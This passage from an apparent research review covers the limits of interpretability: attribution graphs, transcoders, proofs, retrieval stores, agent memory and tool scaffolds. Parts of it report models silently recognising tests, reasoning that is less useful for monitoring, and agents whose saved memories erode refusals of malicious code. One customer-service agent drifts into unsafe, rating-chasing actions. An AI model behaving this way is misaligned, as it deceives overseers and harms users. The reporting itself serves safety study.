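The completeness scores are nearly equal, so most of the difference in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. As a rough check, raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives $0.80^{2.3}$, about 0.60, and $0.78^{3.7}$, about 0.40, which are close to the reported replacement scores.

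Both scores count only influence within the graph, and the graph leaves out how the model computes its attention patterns and normalization scales. In one example, the model must pick the year World War II ended from three lettered options. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that mark the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. A graph with no error nodes would score a perfect 1 on both measures and could still omit these computations.

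The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and other features suppress them when the question is about a familiar person. To explain why the model gave an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

### Testing the graph against the model

A graph also implies what would happen if part of the model changed. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one by one in the original model and measured the effect on later features. Over 20 prompts, the correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others.

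Some of this agreement is automatic, because the experiments freeze attention patterns, which makes a feature's direct effect on another almost certain to match the edge between them. The more informative test is whether the effect then spreads to further features and to the output as predicted.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew over subsequent layers, much faster in the size of the responses than in their direction. They suspect that the frozen normalization scales are the cause. This is plausible because a model that can't rescale a vector after a change can't keep the change from growing, and freezing the scale had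 already distorted estimates of single attention heads' effects in GPT-2 Small.

### Adding attention patterns to the graph

The follow-up by Kamath and colleagues recovers part of what the frozen attention patterns hide. An attention score multiplies a vector from the current position by a vector from an earlier one. If each vector is a sum of features plus an error, the score splits into pairs:

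$$\Big(\sum_i a_i d_i+\epsilon\Big)^{\!\top}W_{QK}\Big(\sum_j a'_j d'_j+\epsilon'\Big)=\sum_{i,j}a_i a'_j\,d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d'_j+\text{terms with an error}$$

Here $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the current position, and the primed symbols are the same quantities at the earlier position. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this split could show that the head attends to "Sally" because a feature for "this word is Aunt" pairs with one for "the previous word was Aunt".

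Using pairs of features makes the explanation much larger. With a hundred active features at each position, each attention head involves 10,000 pairs for every two positions. The errors also enter twice, once from each position. The softmax then converts each score into an attention weight that depends on the scores of all the other positions. To explain why a head attended to one word, researchers may therefore have to explain why it didn't attend to the others.

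*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among features and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. Reporting the unexplained part makes it harder to mistake a readable list of features for a complete explanation of an attention head.

### What the error terms contain

The usual figures can understate the errors in such explanations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates how much worse a model performs when its residual stream at one layer is replaced with the reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

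A common measure makes this damage look small by comparing it with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros and 2.5 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder then "recovers" 95% of the loss, even though a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 could undo a great deal of training. In a reply to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but noted that it's hard to convert a change in loss into computing power, because researchers rarely know the right curve relating the two for a given model. The estimate is also two years old, so it may not describe current autoencoders.

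The errors also have structure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear map from the original activation could predict much of the error, and that larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. Unlike random noise, which would tend to cancel out over many tokens, errors that depend on the activation can carry information that later layers use. They can also build up on particular kinds of input, as in the malware request in scrambled capitals, so a good average score gives little assurance about unusual prompts.

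Researchers can avoid reconstruction errors in the MLPs by using the model's own neurons as the units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made the verb agree with the subject. Those neurons may not perform the whole computation, since a few parts can control an output that many others help to produce. But researchers can still examine the neurons that the circuit leaves out, which they couldn't do if the remainder were an unlabeled error.

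### Transcoders that skip steps

Even a replacement with no error may compute the output differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, demonstrates this with a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. It does so in two steps. The first layer has four neurons:

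$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second has one:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The final answer depends entirely on what the first layer computes. For example, if $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is $2-1=1$. If $b$ were 1 instead, only $g$ would be 1 and $i$ would be 0.

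The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly. But with enough pressure to keep features inactive, it used no second-layer features and instead learned eight first-layer features that worked like a lookup table. Four of these each recognized one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote both layers' outputs directly. A graph built from this transcoder would show two separate one-step paths, one from the inputs to the first layer's results and one from the inputs to the answer. It would show no connection between the first layer's results and the answer, although the real network fails when that connection is cut. Separate transcoders for each layer learned the correct two steps.

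The training penalty favors the shortcut because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes, which grows more slowly than the sum of their lengths. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$, whereas four separate features that each write one such vector have a total of 4. An early feature that is already active can therefore do later layers' work while adding little to the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues had warned that a transcoder might reach the right activations by the wrong mechanism, and the toy network shows that the training objective can favor this.

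The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in graphs from separate transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers. The two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different projects, so differences in training could explain some of the contrast.

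The two kinds of transcoder also led to different accounts of how Gemma recites the MIT software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Separate transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them made the model write "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested that the model had memorized the text. The steering result is good evidence that Gemma uses something like the verb features. But nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, so the result can't show which graph is closer to it overall, and the paper calls its evidence from real models preliminary.

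### Proofs that must cover everything

A mathematical proof about a model's accuracy can rule out mistakes on inputs nobody has tried, which running more prompts can't do. The proof also has to account for every component, because an unexamined one might change the answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed such proofs as a test of interpretability in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small attention-only transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list.

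The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, that takes $64^4$ runs, or about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model, and each extra place multiplies the number of runs by 64. A shorter proof has to use an explanation, such as that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. The explanation lets the proof cover many inputs together, but the proof must assume the worst case for the whole group, so the accuracy it guarantees is usually lower than the true one. One can therefore judge an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how close the proved accuracy is to the true one. Both measures are needed, because testing every input proves the exact accuracy without any explanation, and a one-line proof can guarantee an accuracy of at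 least 0%.

Gross and colleagues identified the main obstacle to scaling as the build-up of errors with no apparent structure. Suppose the explained part of a model puts the right answer 5 ahead of its rivals, and ten unexplained terms can each shift that lead by up to 0.4. In the worst case they reduce the lead by 4, so we can still prove that the model is right. With a hundred such terms, the worst-case reduction is 40 and the proof fails. If the terms had random signs, their total would typically be only about $0.4\times\sqrt{100}=4$, and the model would usually be right. But we can't use that randomness in a proof without showing that it holds, which would require understanding the terms.

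A language model has billions of parameters and too many possible inputs to list. A proof about its behavior would also have to bound how much the normalization scale varies across all inputs, because it could not fix the scale at its value on one prompt. No current explanation of a language model comes close to this standard.

### Whether to aim for a full explanation

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a new focus on solving problems that bear directly on AI safety and checking progress with experiments. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had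 long aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has to investigate cases in which its models did something unwanted, and these investigations often depend on what the model was representing when it acted. Neither the monitoring nor the investigations can wait for a complete account of the model, which has proved difficult to achieve.

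Partial explanations have already been useful for such work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model represented that someone was testing it but didn't say so. Attribution graphs can also help, even though they are incomplete. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trained a classifier on the structure of these graphs, and it could predict which steps of a model's reasoning were wrong. The patterns that indicated errors differed between kinds of task, so such a classifier may not work on kinds it wasn't trained on.

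The case for reverse engineering whole models has also become stronger. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons too early. He attributes much of the evidence for superposition, which would make single neurons hard to read, to poor tools and to design flaws in early models. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

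These percentages measure how many neurons have a readable meaning, not how much of the model's computation those neurons account for. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations, and the SoLU study found that unrelated meanings reappeared among weak activations. A related Goodfire study found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised the loss by only 2.9%, but by Bushnaq's reasoning, even that increase could correspond to a substantial loss of ability. Knowing when every neuron fires would also not explain the attention patterns or the normalization scale.

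testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied to the Goodfire work by recalling an original purpose of the field, which was to anticipate problems before they appear, including in situations unlike the training data. This is where coverage matters most. If a behavior occurs on one prompt in 10,000, an explanation that misses it completely can still account for 99.99% of prompts. Partial tools are enough when the aim is to find a problem, because one confirmed finding is useful whatever else the tool missed. To conclude that a model has no such problem, researchers would need to know what the unexplained part can do.

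Anthropic's current tools are better suited to finding problems. Its production monitors build on methods that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their method to produce descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt, but didn't directly train it for accuracy. Even an accurate description would cover only what the residual stream contains at one point, not which components put it there or what later components do with it.

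## What behavior sits in retrieval stores and agent memory?

Many AI systems keep some of their information outside the model, in a retrieval store that they search while running. Unlike Engram's learned tables, which are part of the trained model and normally stay fixed after training, a retrieval store can gain or lose entries at any time. The system's behavior can therefore change while its weights stay the same.

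How much of a store's influence an analysis of the model can detect depends on where the store enters the computation. Some systems mix a store's predictions into the model's output probabilities, some feed the retrieved text into the model's layers, and most current ones paste that text into the prompt.

### Mixing a store into the output

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a store to a language model that had already finished training. They ran the model over a large text and saved one entry for each token, consisting of the vector the model had computed for the preceding text and the token that came next. To predict a new token, their system, kNN-LM, computes the vector for the current text and finds the nearest saved vectors. Each of these neighbors votes for the token saved with it, and closer neighbors count for more:

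$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i=y}e^{-d_i}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i}},\qquad p(y)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

Here $d_i$ is the squared distance to neighbor $i$, $v_i$ is its saved token, $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the model's own prediction, and λ is the weight given to the store.

Suppose a text breaks off after "The museum opened in", and the only possible next tokens are 1912 and 1913. The model gives 1912 a probability of 0.6. The store returns three neighbors, which vote for 1913 at distance 1, 1913 at distance 2 and 1912 at distance 3. With λ at 0.25, the value that worked best in the main experiment,

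$$p_{\text{kNN}}(1913)=\frac{e^{-1}+e^{-2}}{e^{-1}+e^{-2}+e^{-3}}=\frac{0.368+0.135}{0.553}=0.91$$

$$p(1913)=0.25\times0.91+0.75\times0.4=0.53$$

The system now ranks 1913 above 1912, although the model alone does the reverse. Direct logit attribution would correctly explain the model's ranking but not the system's. The store acts after the unembedding, so no attention head or MLP layer carries its effect.

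On WikiText-103, the store lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it contained only text the model had already trained on. It helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. A store of new text helped more. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, which fell to 13.73 with a store built from 3 billion tokens. Training a model on all 3 billion tokens lowered perplexity only to 15.17.

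The stored entries don't explain all of the improvement that kNN-LM gets from its retrieval store. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) studied the case where the store holds the model's own training text, and recovered 55% of the gain without retrieval by combining predictions from two of the model's internal vectors. The model alone predicts from the output of its last layer, while kNN-LM also searches the store with a vector from inside that layer, so adding the store gives the system a second vector to use. Comparing the system with and without its store can therefore overstate how much the stored entries contribute.

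### Reading a store inside the layers

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) introduced RETRO, which uses its store earlier in the computation. RETRO splits text into chunks and uses a separate model to find similar chunks in a database. An encoder processes each retrieved chunk together with the text that followed it in its source document. As the main model predicts the next chunk, some of its layers attend to the encoder's output. On certain datasets, RETRO matched ordinary models with ten times as many parameters.

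The RETRO team concluded that only a modest part of this gain came from test text that was also in the database. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, reached a different conclusion after rebuilding RETRO with 425 million parameters. Retrieval lowered the rebuilt model's loss by 11% overall, with the largest reduction on code (42%) and the smallest on Wikipedia (3%).

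Norlund and colleagues then sorted the test tokens by their overlap with the retrieved text. If the test text and a retrieved chunk both contain "opened in 1913", but the words before "opened" differ, the token 1913 has an overlap of three. Nearly all of the improvement from retrieval came on tokens that also appeared in the retrieved text. On the other tokens, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance. The RETRO team had found gains on chunks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with the database, and took them as a sign of generalization. Norlund and colleagues argue that the few shared tokens could have produced those gains, and that the model mostly copies.

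The database helped the rebuilt model mainly by supplying the exact words that came next, so studying the weights could reveal how the model copies but not which words it will find to copy. Overlap with the retrieved text doesn't by itself prove copying, because a model could use its own knowledge to choose which retrieved word fits. The rebuilt model's dataset was also much smaller than the original's, at 52 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion, and a larger system might be better at combining retrieved text with its own knowledge.

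### Keeping facts in a database

Pasting retrieved text into the prompt requires no change to the model. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tested this approach as a comparison for their own method. They gave a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 the four most relevant Wikipedia articles before each question, and its score on T-REx, a test of completing factual statements, rose from 28.4% to 75.8%. But an ordinary model also stores facts in its weights, so a correct answer could come from either source.

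One method trains a model to look up specific facts in a database instead of storing them in its weights. A language model first marked facts, such as a person's birthplace, in 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which gave 54.6 million database entries. In the training text, a lookup comes before each of these facts. The model learns to write the lookup, but the training loss excludes the fact itself, so memorizing the fact doesn't lower the loss. When the trained model writes a lookup, the system finds the closest matching entry and inserts its value into the text.

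In *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model searches the database with one of its internal vectors instead of a written lookup. The entries are short passages of text, about 240 million of them from Wikipedia. Both teams also switched off the database in the finished model. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. FactScore measures the share of claims in generated biographies that are correct, and PopQA tests facts about less well-known subjects.

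| Study | Test | Ordinary model | With database | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues | FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues | T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Feldman and colleagues | PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues | FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

On T-REx, both models did much worse without their databases than the ordinary models did, which suggests that their weights hold fewer facts. This is assigned computation, and the comparison shows that the design at least partly worked. Some facts remained in the weights, since the first model still completed 38.5% of the statements without its database.

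As with Engram's tables, switching off the database puts the model in a condition it wasn't trained on, which could explain some of the drop. The biography scores are harder to interpret because the second model still scored 18.7 without its database, compared with 10.0 for the ordinary model. It may have made fewer specific claims, which would raise the share that are correct even if the model stored no more facts.

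Testing a model on invented facts separates knowledge in its database from knowledge in its weights more cleanly. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictional authors, whom the model could not have known about beforehand. They trained a model with these facts in its database, then deleted the entries covering 5% of the data. A statistical test on the deleted facts could not distinguish the model from one that had never seen them, and the model kept its other abilities. It had therefore been answering from the database, with no usable copy of the facts in its weights. Its training loss on the facts had also stayed high, whereas ordinary training quickly reduced it.

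When facts are stored in a database, the model still has to find them. Feldman and colleagues found that most errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and some from not searching at all. The model rarely misused a correct entry after retrieving it. Even a complete explanation of how the model uses retrieved facts would therefore miss the cause of most of these errors.

### Agents that remember past tasks

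In the systems described so far, people or automated tools build the store before the model uses it. Agents can also build their own stores by saving notes, user preferences or solutions to past problems in files. The scaffold then adds relevant entries to later prompts. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested whether this kind of memory can weaken a model's safety behavior.

The researchers ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarizes strategies from its earlier attempts, on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times and saved what it had learned. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with and without the saved material in the prompt.

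The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the memories and 54.4% with them, although its weights were the same in both conditions. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the memories, the model neither refused nor wrote code that counted as a successful attack. The designers intended the memory to make the agent better at programming, and its effect on refusals is overlooked computation.

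The two prompts differed in more than the memories. The prompt without memories only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. The prompt with memories was longer and also allowed the model to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. This encouragement might reduce refusals by itself. The wording matters, because telling the model to treat the memories only as a reference and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9% and lowered successful attacks to 13.1%.

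In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves for 40 made-up cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three successful and three failed past interactions. The memories favored actions that had earned good ratings but were wrong for the new case. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models made no unsafe choices without the memories, but with them an average of about 72% of their choices were unsafe. The reference-only instruction lowered this to 51%. The results show how readily models follow misleading memories, but they don't measure how often an agent would produce such memories.

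In one simulation, an agent produced its own misleading record. The agent handled 100 rounds of customer service requests and saved the ratings it received. Its behavior stayed stable until about round 60, when unsafe responses rose sharply. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. A safety test at round 50 would have missed the problem, and examining the model's weights would not have helped predict it.

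### Memories or just longer prompts?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect with other agents and controlled for prompt length. Their agents collected memories only from harmless tasks. In one set of experiments, the researchers tested seven models on three safety benchmarks before and after adding memories, and the rate of harmful behavior rose in all 21 comparisons.

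The control replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that succeeded on BrowserART, which tests web browsing, and SafeAgentBench, which tests agents in a simulated household.

| Model | Browser, no memories | Browser, memories | Browser, longer prompt | Household, no memories | Household, memories | Household, longer prompt |
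|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Longer prompts had little effect on browsing, so length does not explain the increase there. The household results are noisier. Qwen3-235B's harmful rate rose by 2.6 points with memories and fell by the same amount with a longer prompt, so the rise could easily be chance.

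Some of the increase reflects greater ability. The researchers read the cases in which memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the memories showed the agent how to format its output. Without the memories, the agent had failed at the harmful task instead of declining it. In most of the other cases, the memories contained steps for completing tasks, and the agent followed similar steps where it should have stopped.

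This objection doesn't apply to the refusal rates that Shao and colleagues measured, because they counted only clear refusals. Together, the two studies are good evidence that harmless memories can weaken safety behavior, although each leaves open a question that the other addresses on different tasks.

Memories can also make agents more cautious. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added records of the agent refusing harmful requests, harmful behavior rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the EchoSafe system deliberately uses memory to adapt its safety decisions to the context.

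Other researchers have since built tests for these effects. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares models with and without accumulated memories, following the approach of Shao and colleagues. *MemEvoBench* (2026) starts from a memory pool built to resemble one left by earlier interactions. Removing the pool substantially lowered the rate of successful attacks in a question-answering test. A-MEM, a more realistic memory system, showed similar weaknesses.

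*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could change how they stored and retrieved memories. After such changes, the assistants failed 89 of 240 safety tests, while matched assistants without the changes failed none. That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for tests that only the changed assistant would fail. The changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%) across all the test versions the researchers tried, which included versions for assistants that changed their instructions or tools instead of their memory. This smaller difference is a better guide to the general effect, although the search influenced those versions too.

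The same team built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and blocks responses likely to cause harm. On Kimi K2.5, it caught 89% of the harmful outputs that followed memory changes. Across all three kinds of change, it wrongly flagged about 10% of safe responses. The monitor works only if the risk appears in the written reasoning, which some developers hide or summarize.

### What the weights can and cannot show

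Zhao, Zhang and colleagues write an agent with memory as

$$y=\pi_\theta\big([x;\,M(x)]\big),$$

where $x$ is the task, $M(x)$ is what the agent retrieves for it, θ is the model's weights and $y$ is the output. In these experiments, θ stays fixed while $M$ changes. An analysis of the weights alone would give the same result for the coding agent that refused 99% of malicious requests and the one that refused 54%.

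Researchers can learn more by running the model with the memories in its prompt. Attention heads then move information from the retrieved text as they do from any other tokens. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3-32B by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, then averaging over the tokens in that part. The memories kept a strong influence into the deepest layers, while the influence of the extra instructions used as a length control faded.

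The researchers call this evidence that the memories caused the unsafe behavior, but gradients only estimate influence. The gradient measure also compares parts of the prompt only with each other, so it can't measure how much of an answer came from knowledge in the weights. The length control is stronger evidence, because harmful behavior returned to nearly its original rate when the researchers replaced the memories.

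A complete account of how the model reads its prompt would still leave $M(x)$ unknown. A researcher might show that certain heads copy a year from retrieved text, and this could hold for any store, but the answer would still depend on which year the store supplies. When an agent writes its own memories, what the store supplies depends on tasks the agent hasn't done yet and ratings it hasn't received.

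People can often read and delete individual entries in a store, which is an advantage over weights. But reading entries one at a time is not enough to find the problem. The memories that made the browsing agents less safe all came from harmless tasks, so a filter that looked only for harmful content would probably have missed them. In tests with GPT-4o, harmful behavior also increased as the agent retrieved more of these memories at once.

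## What behavior sits in tools and scaffolding?

A retrieval store supplies an agent with information. A tool can also do part of the work, as when a calculator multiplies two numbers. The scaffold carries text between the tool and the model. Many developers call the scaffold a harness, and several of the systems below take their names from that word.

### One calculation, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent with a calculator for 4,817 × 2,306.

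| Step | What happens | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code joins the question and a description of the calculator into one prompt | Scaffold |
| 2 | The model writes the call `multiply(4817, 2306)` | Weights |
| 3 | Code recognizes the call and passes the two numbers on | Scaffold |
| 4 | The calculator returns 11108002 | Tool |
| 5 | Code adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again | Scaffold |
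| 6 | The model writes that the answer is 11,108,002 | Weights |
| 7 | Code finds no further call and shows the answer to the user | Scaffold |

A researcher might explain step 2 by finding a circuit in the model that recognizes a request for arithmetic, selects the calculator and copies the two numbers into the call. Another circuit, which copies the result into the answer, would explain step 6. Neither circuit would explain the multiplication, which the calculator does.

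We can check this by swapping the calculator for one that adds. Step 2 stays the same because the model hasn't seen a result. Step 4 returns 7,123, and a model that just copies the result will give the wrong answer. A capable model might notice that 7,123 is far too small, so its own arithmetic could still matter in step 6. The scaffold can also change the answer. If it cut every tool result to five characters to save space, the model would receive 11108.

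Researchers have begun to locate the circuits behind step 2. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching between requests for different tools. In Gemma 3 4B, two attention heads in the middle of the network had the largest effects on the original tool's score. In a Qwen model, the strongest attention heads and MLP layers had about equally large effects. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) examines the decision whether to call a tool, which depends on the tool definitions and call templates as well as the user's request. In the example, the scaffold supplies those definitions in step 1, so even the model's decision depends partly on text that the scaffold's author wrote.

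Whether the arithmetic happens in the tool also depends on the model. In *Lomekwi* (2026), agents had to discover which of several tools could solve a problem. The smallest models couldn't do the arithmetic, so they needed the tool, while the largest tended to work out the answer without the tools. When the prompt stated that exactly one tool would solve the problem, the largest models resumed exploring the tools. Under that prompt, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved 119 of 180 problems itself and still averaged 5.6 tool calls per attempt.

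### Memorizing facts or looking them up

A model can also rely on a tool for facts. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares models that memorize facts with models that learn to request them from a database. The facts came from made-up biographies that listed each person's birthplace, birth date, address and occupation.

Their first theorem is a counting argument. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every set of facts it might have to learn. With $N$ people and $|V_a|$ possible values for attribute $a$,

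$$2^{bP}\ge\Big(\prod_a|V_a|\Big)^{N}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\ge\frac{N}{b}\sum_a\log_2|V_a| .$$

In the experiments, the four attributes had 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, or about 31 bits per person. Language models typically store around 2 bits per parameter, according to earlier work the team cites, so memorizing these attributes for 1,000 people would take roughly 16,000 parameters.

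The second theorem shows that a transformer with at most eight blocks can answer every such question correctly if it can query the database. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people or values. The proof constructs the circuit by hand. Some attention heads identify which attribute the question is about, and the model writes the matching start of a query. An induction head copies the person's name into the query, and a similar mechanism copies the returned value into the answer. As with the calculator, one could understand this circuit completely without learning any of the facts it retrieves.

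The parameter count in the theorem excludes the database, which still has to store those 31 bits for every person, so storage still limits the system as a whole. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out what training does, Houliston and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters and recorded the smallest size that could recall 95% of the facts. Without a database, the models needed about 8 more parameters for each extra fact, or about one parameter per bit. With a database, the required size stopped growing at about 1,000 facts.

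Models trained on fewer than 1,000 facts mostly memorized them, even though they had a database. When given a database of new facts, they did worse than a model that always guesses the same value. Models trained on more than 1,000 facts learned to write queries that also worked for new databases. The designers meant the models to look facts up in the database in both cases, but the models used it as intended only when there were too many facts to memorize. Accuracy on the training facts would not have revealed this difference.

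The team also taught 500 to 50,000 facts to pretrained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorizing them lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible ending for a passage, and the smaller models lost the most. Learning to use the database left the scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps.

All these facts were presented in fixed sentence patterns, so the results may understate what weights can do. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) finds that models trained on a bare statement learn to recite the fact but are much worse at using it. Training on varied restatements shrank the gap between reciting and using a fact from 27.4 points to 5.4.

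Lin and Xu (2025) make an argument about computation similar to the one Houliston and colleagues make about facts. They prove that a Python interpreter lets a model solve problems in ways it otherwise couldn't, including with strategies that would take too many tokens to write out.

### Scaffolds that models write

People wrote the scaffolds in those experiments, but in *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own for text games. In a chess competition between language models, 78% of Flash's losses came from illegal moves. For each game, Flash therefore wrote a function that checks whether a move is legal. During play, the scaffold prompts the model for a move, runs the check and, if the move fails the check, prompts it again with a warning.

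Flash revised each program after seeing which moves had failed, for an average of 14.5 rounds. In test runs of the finished code, every move was legal in all 145 games. According to the paper's abstract, the scaffold prevents all illegal moves, but the paper's results from actual play show some in 7 of 16 one-player games. The worst was a sliding-tile puzzle, where 96.6% of moves were legal, up from 84.7% without the scaffold.

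The table gives the average reward on those 16 games, where 1 is the maximum.

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with scaffold | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Code alone | 0.870 |

In 16 two-player games, Flash with its scaffold won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

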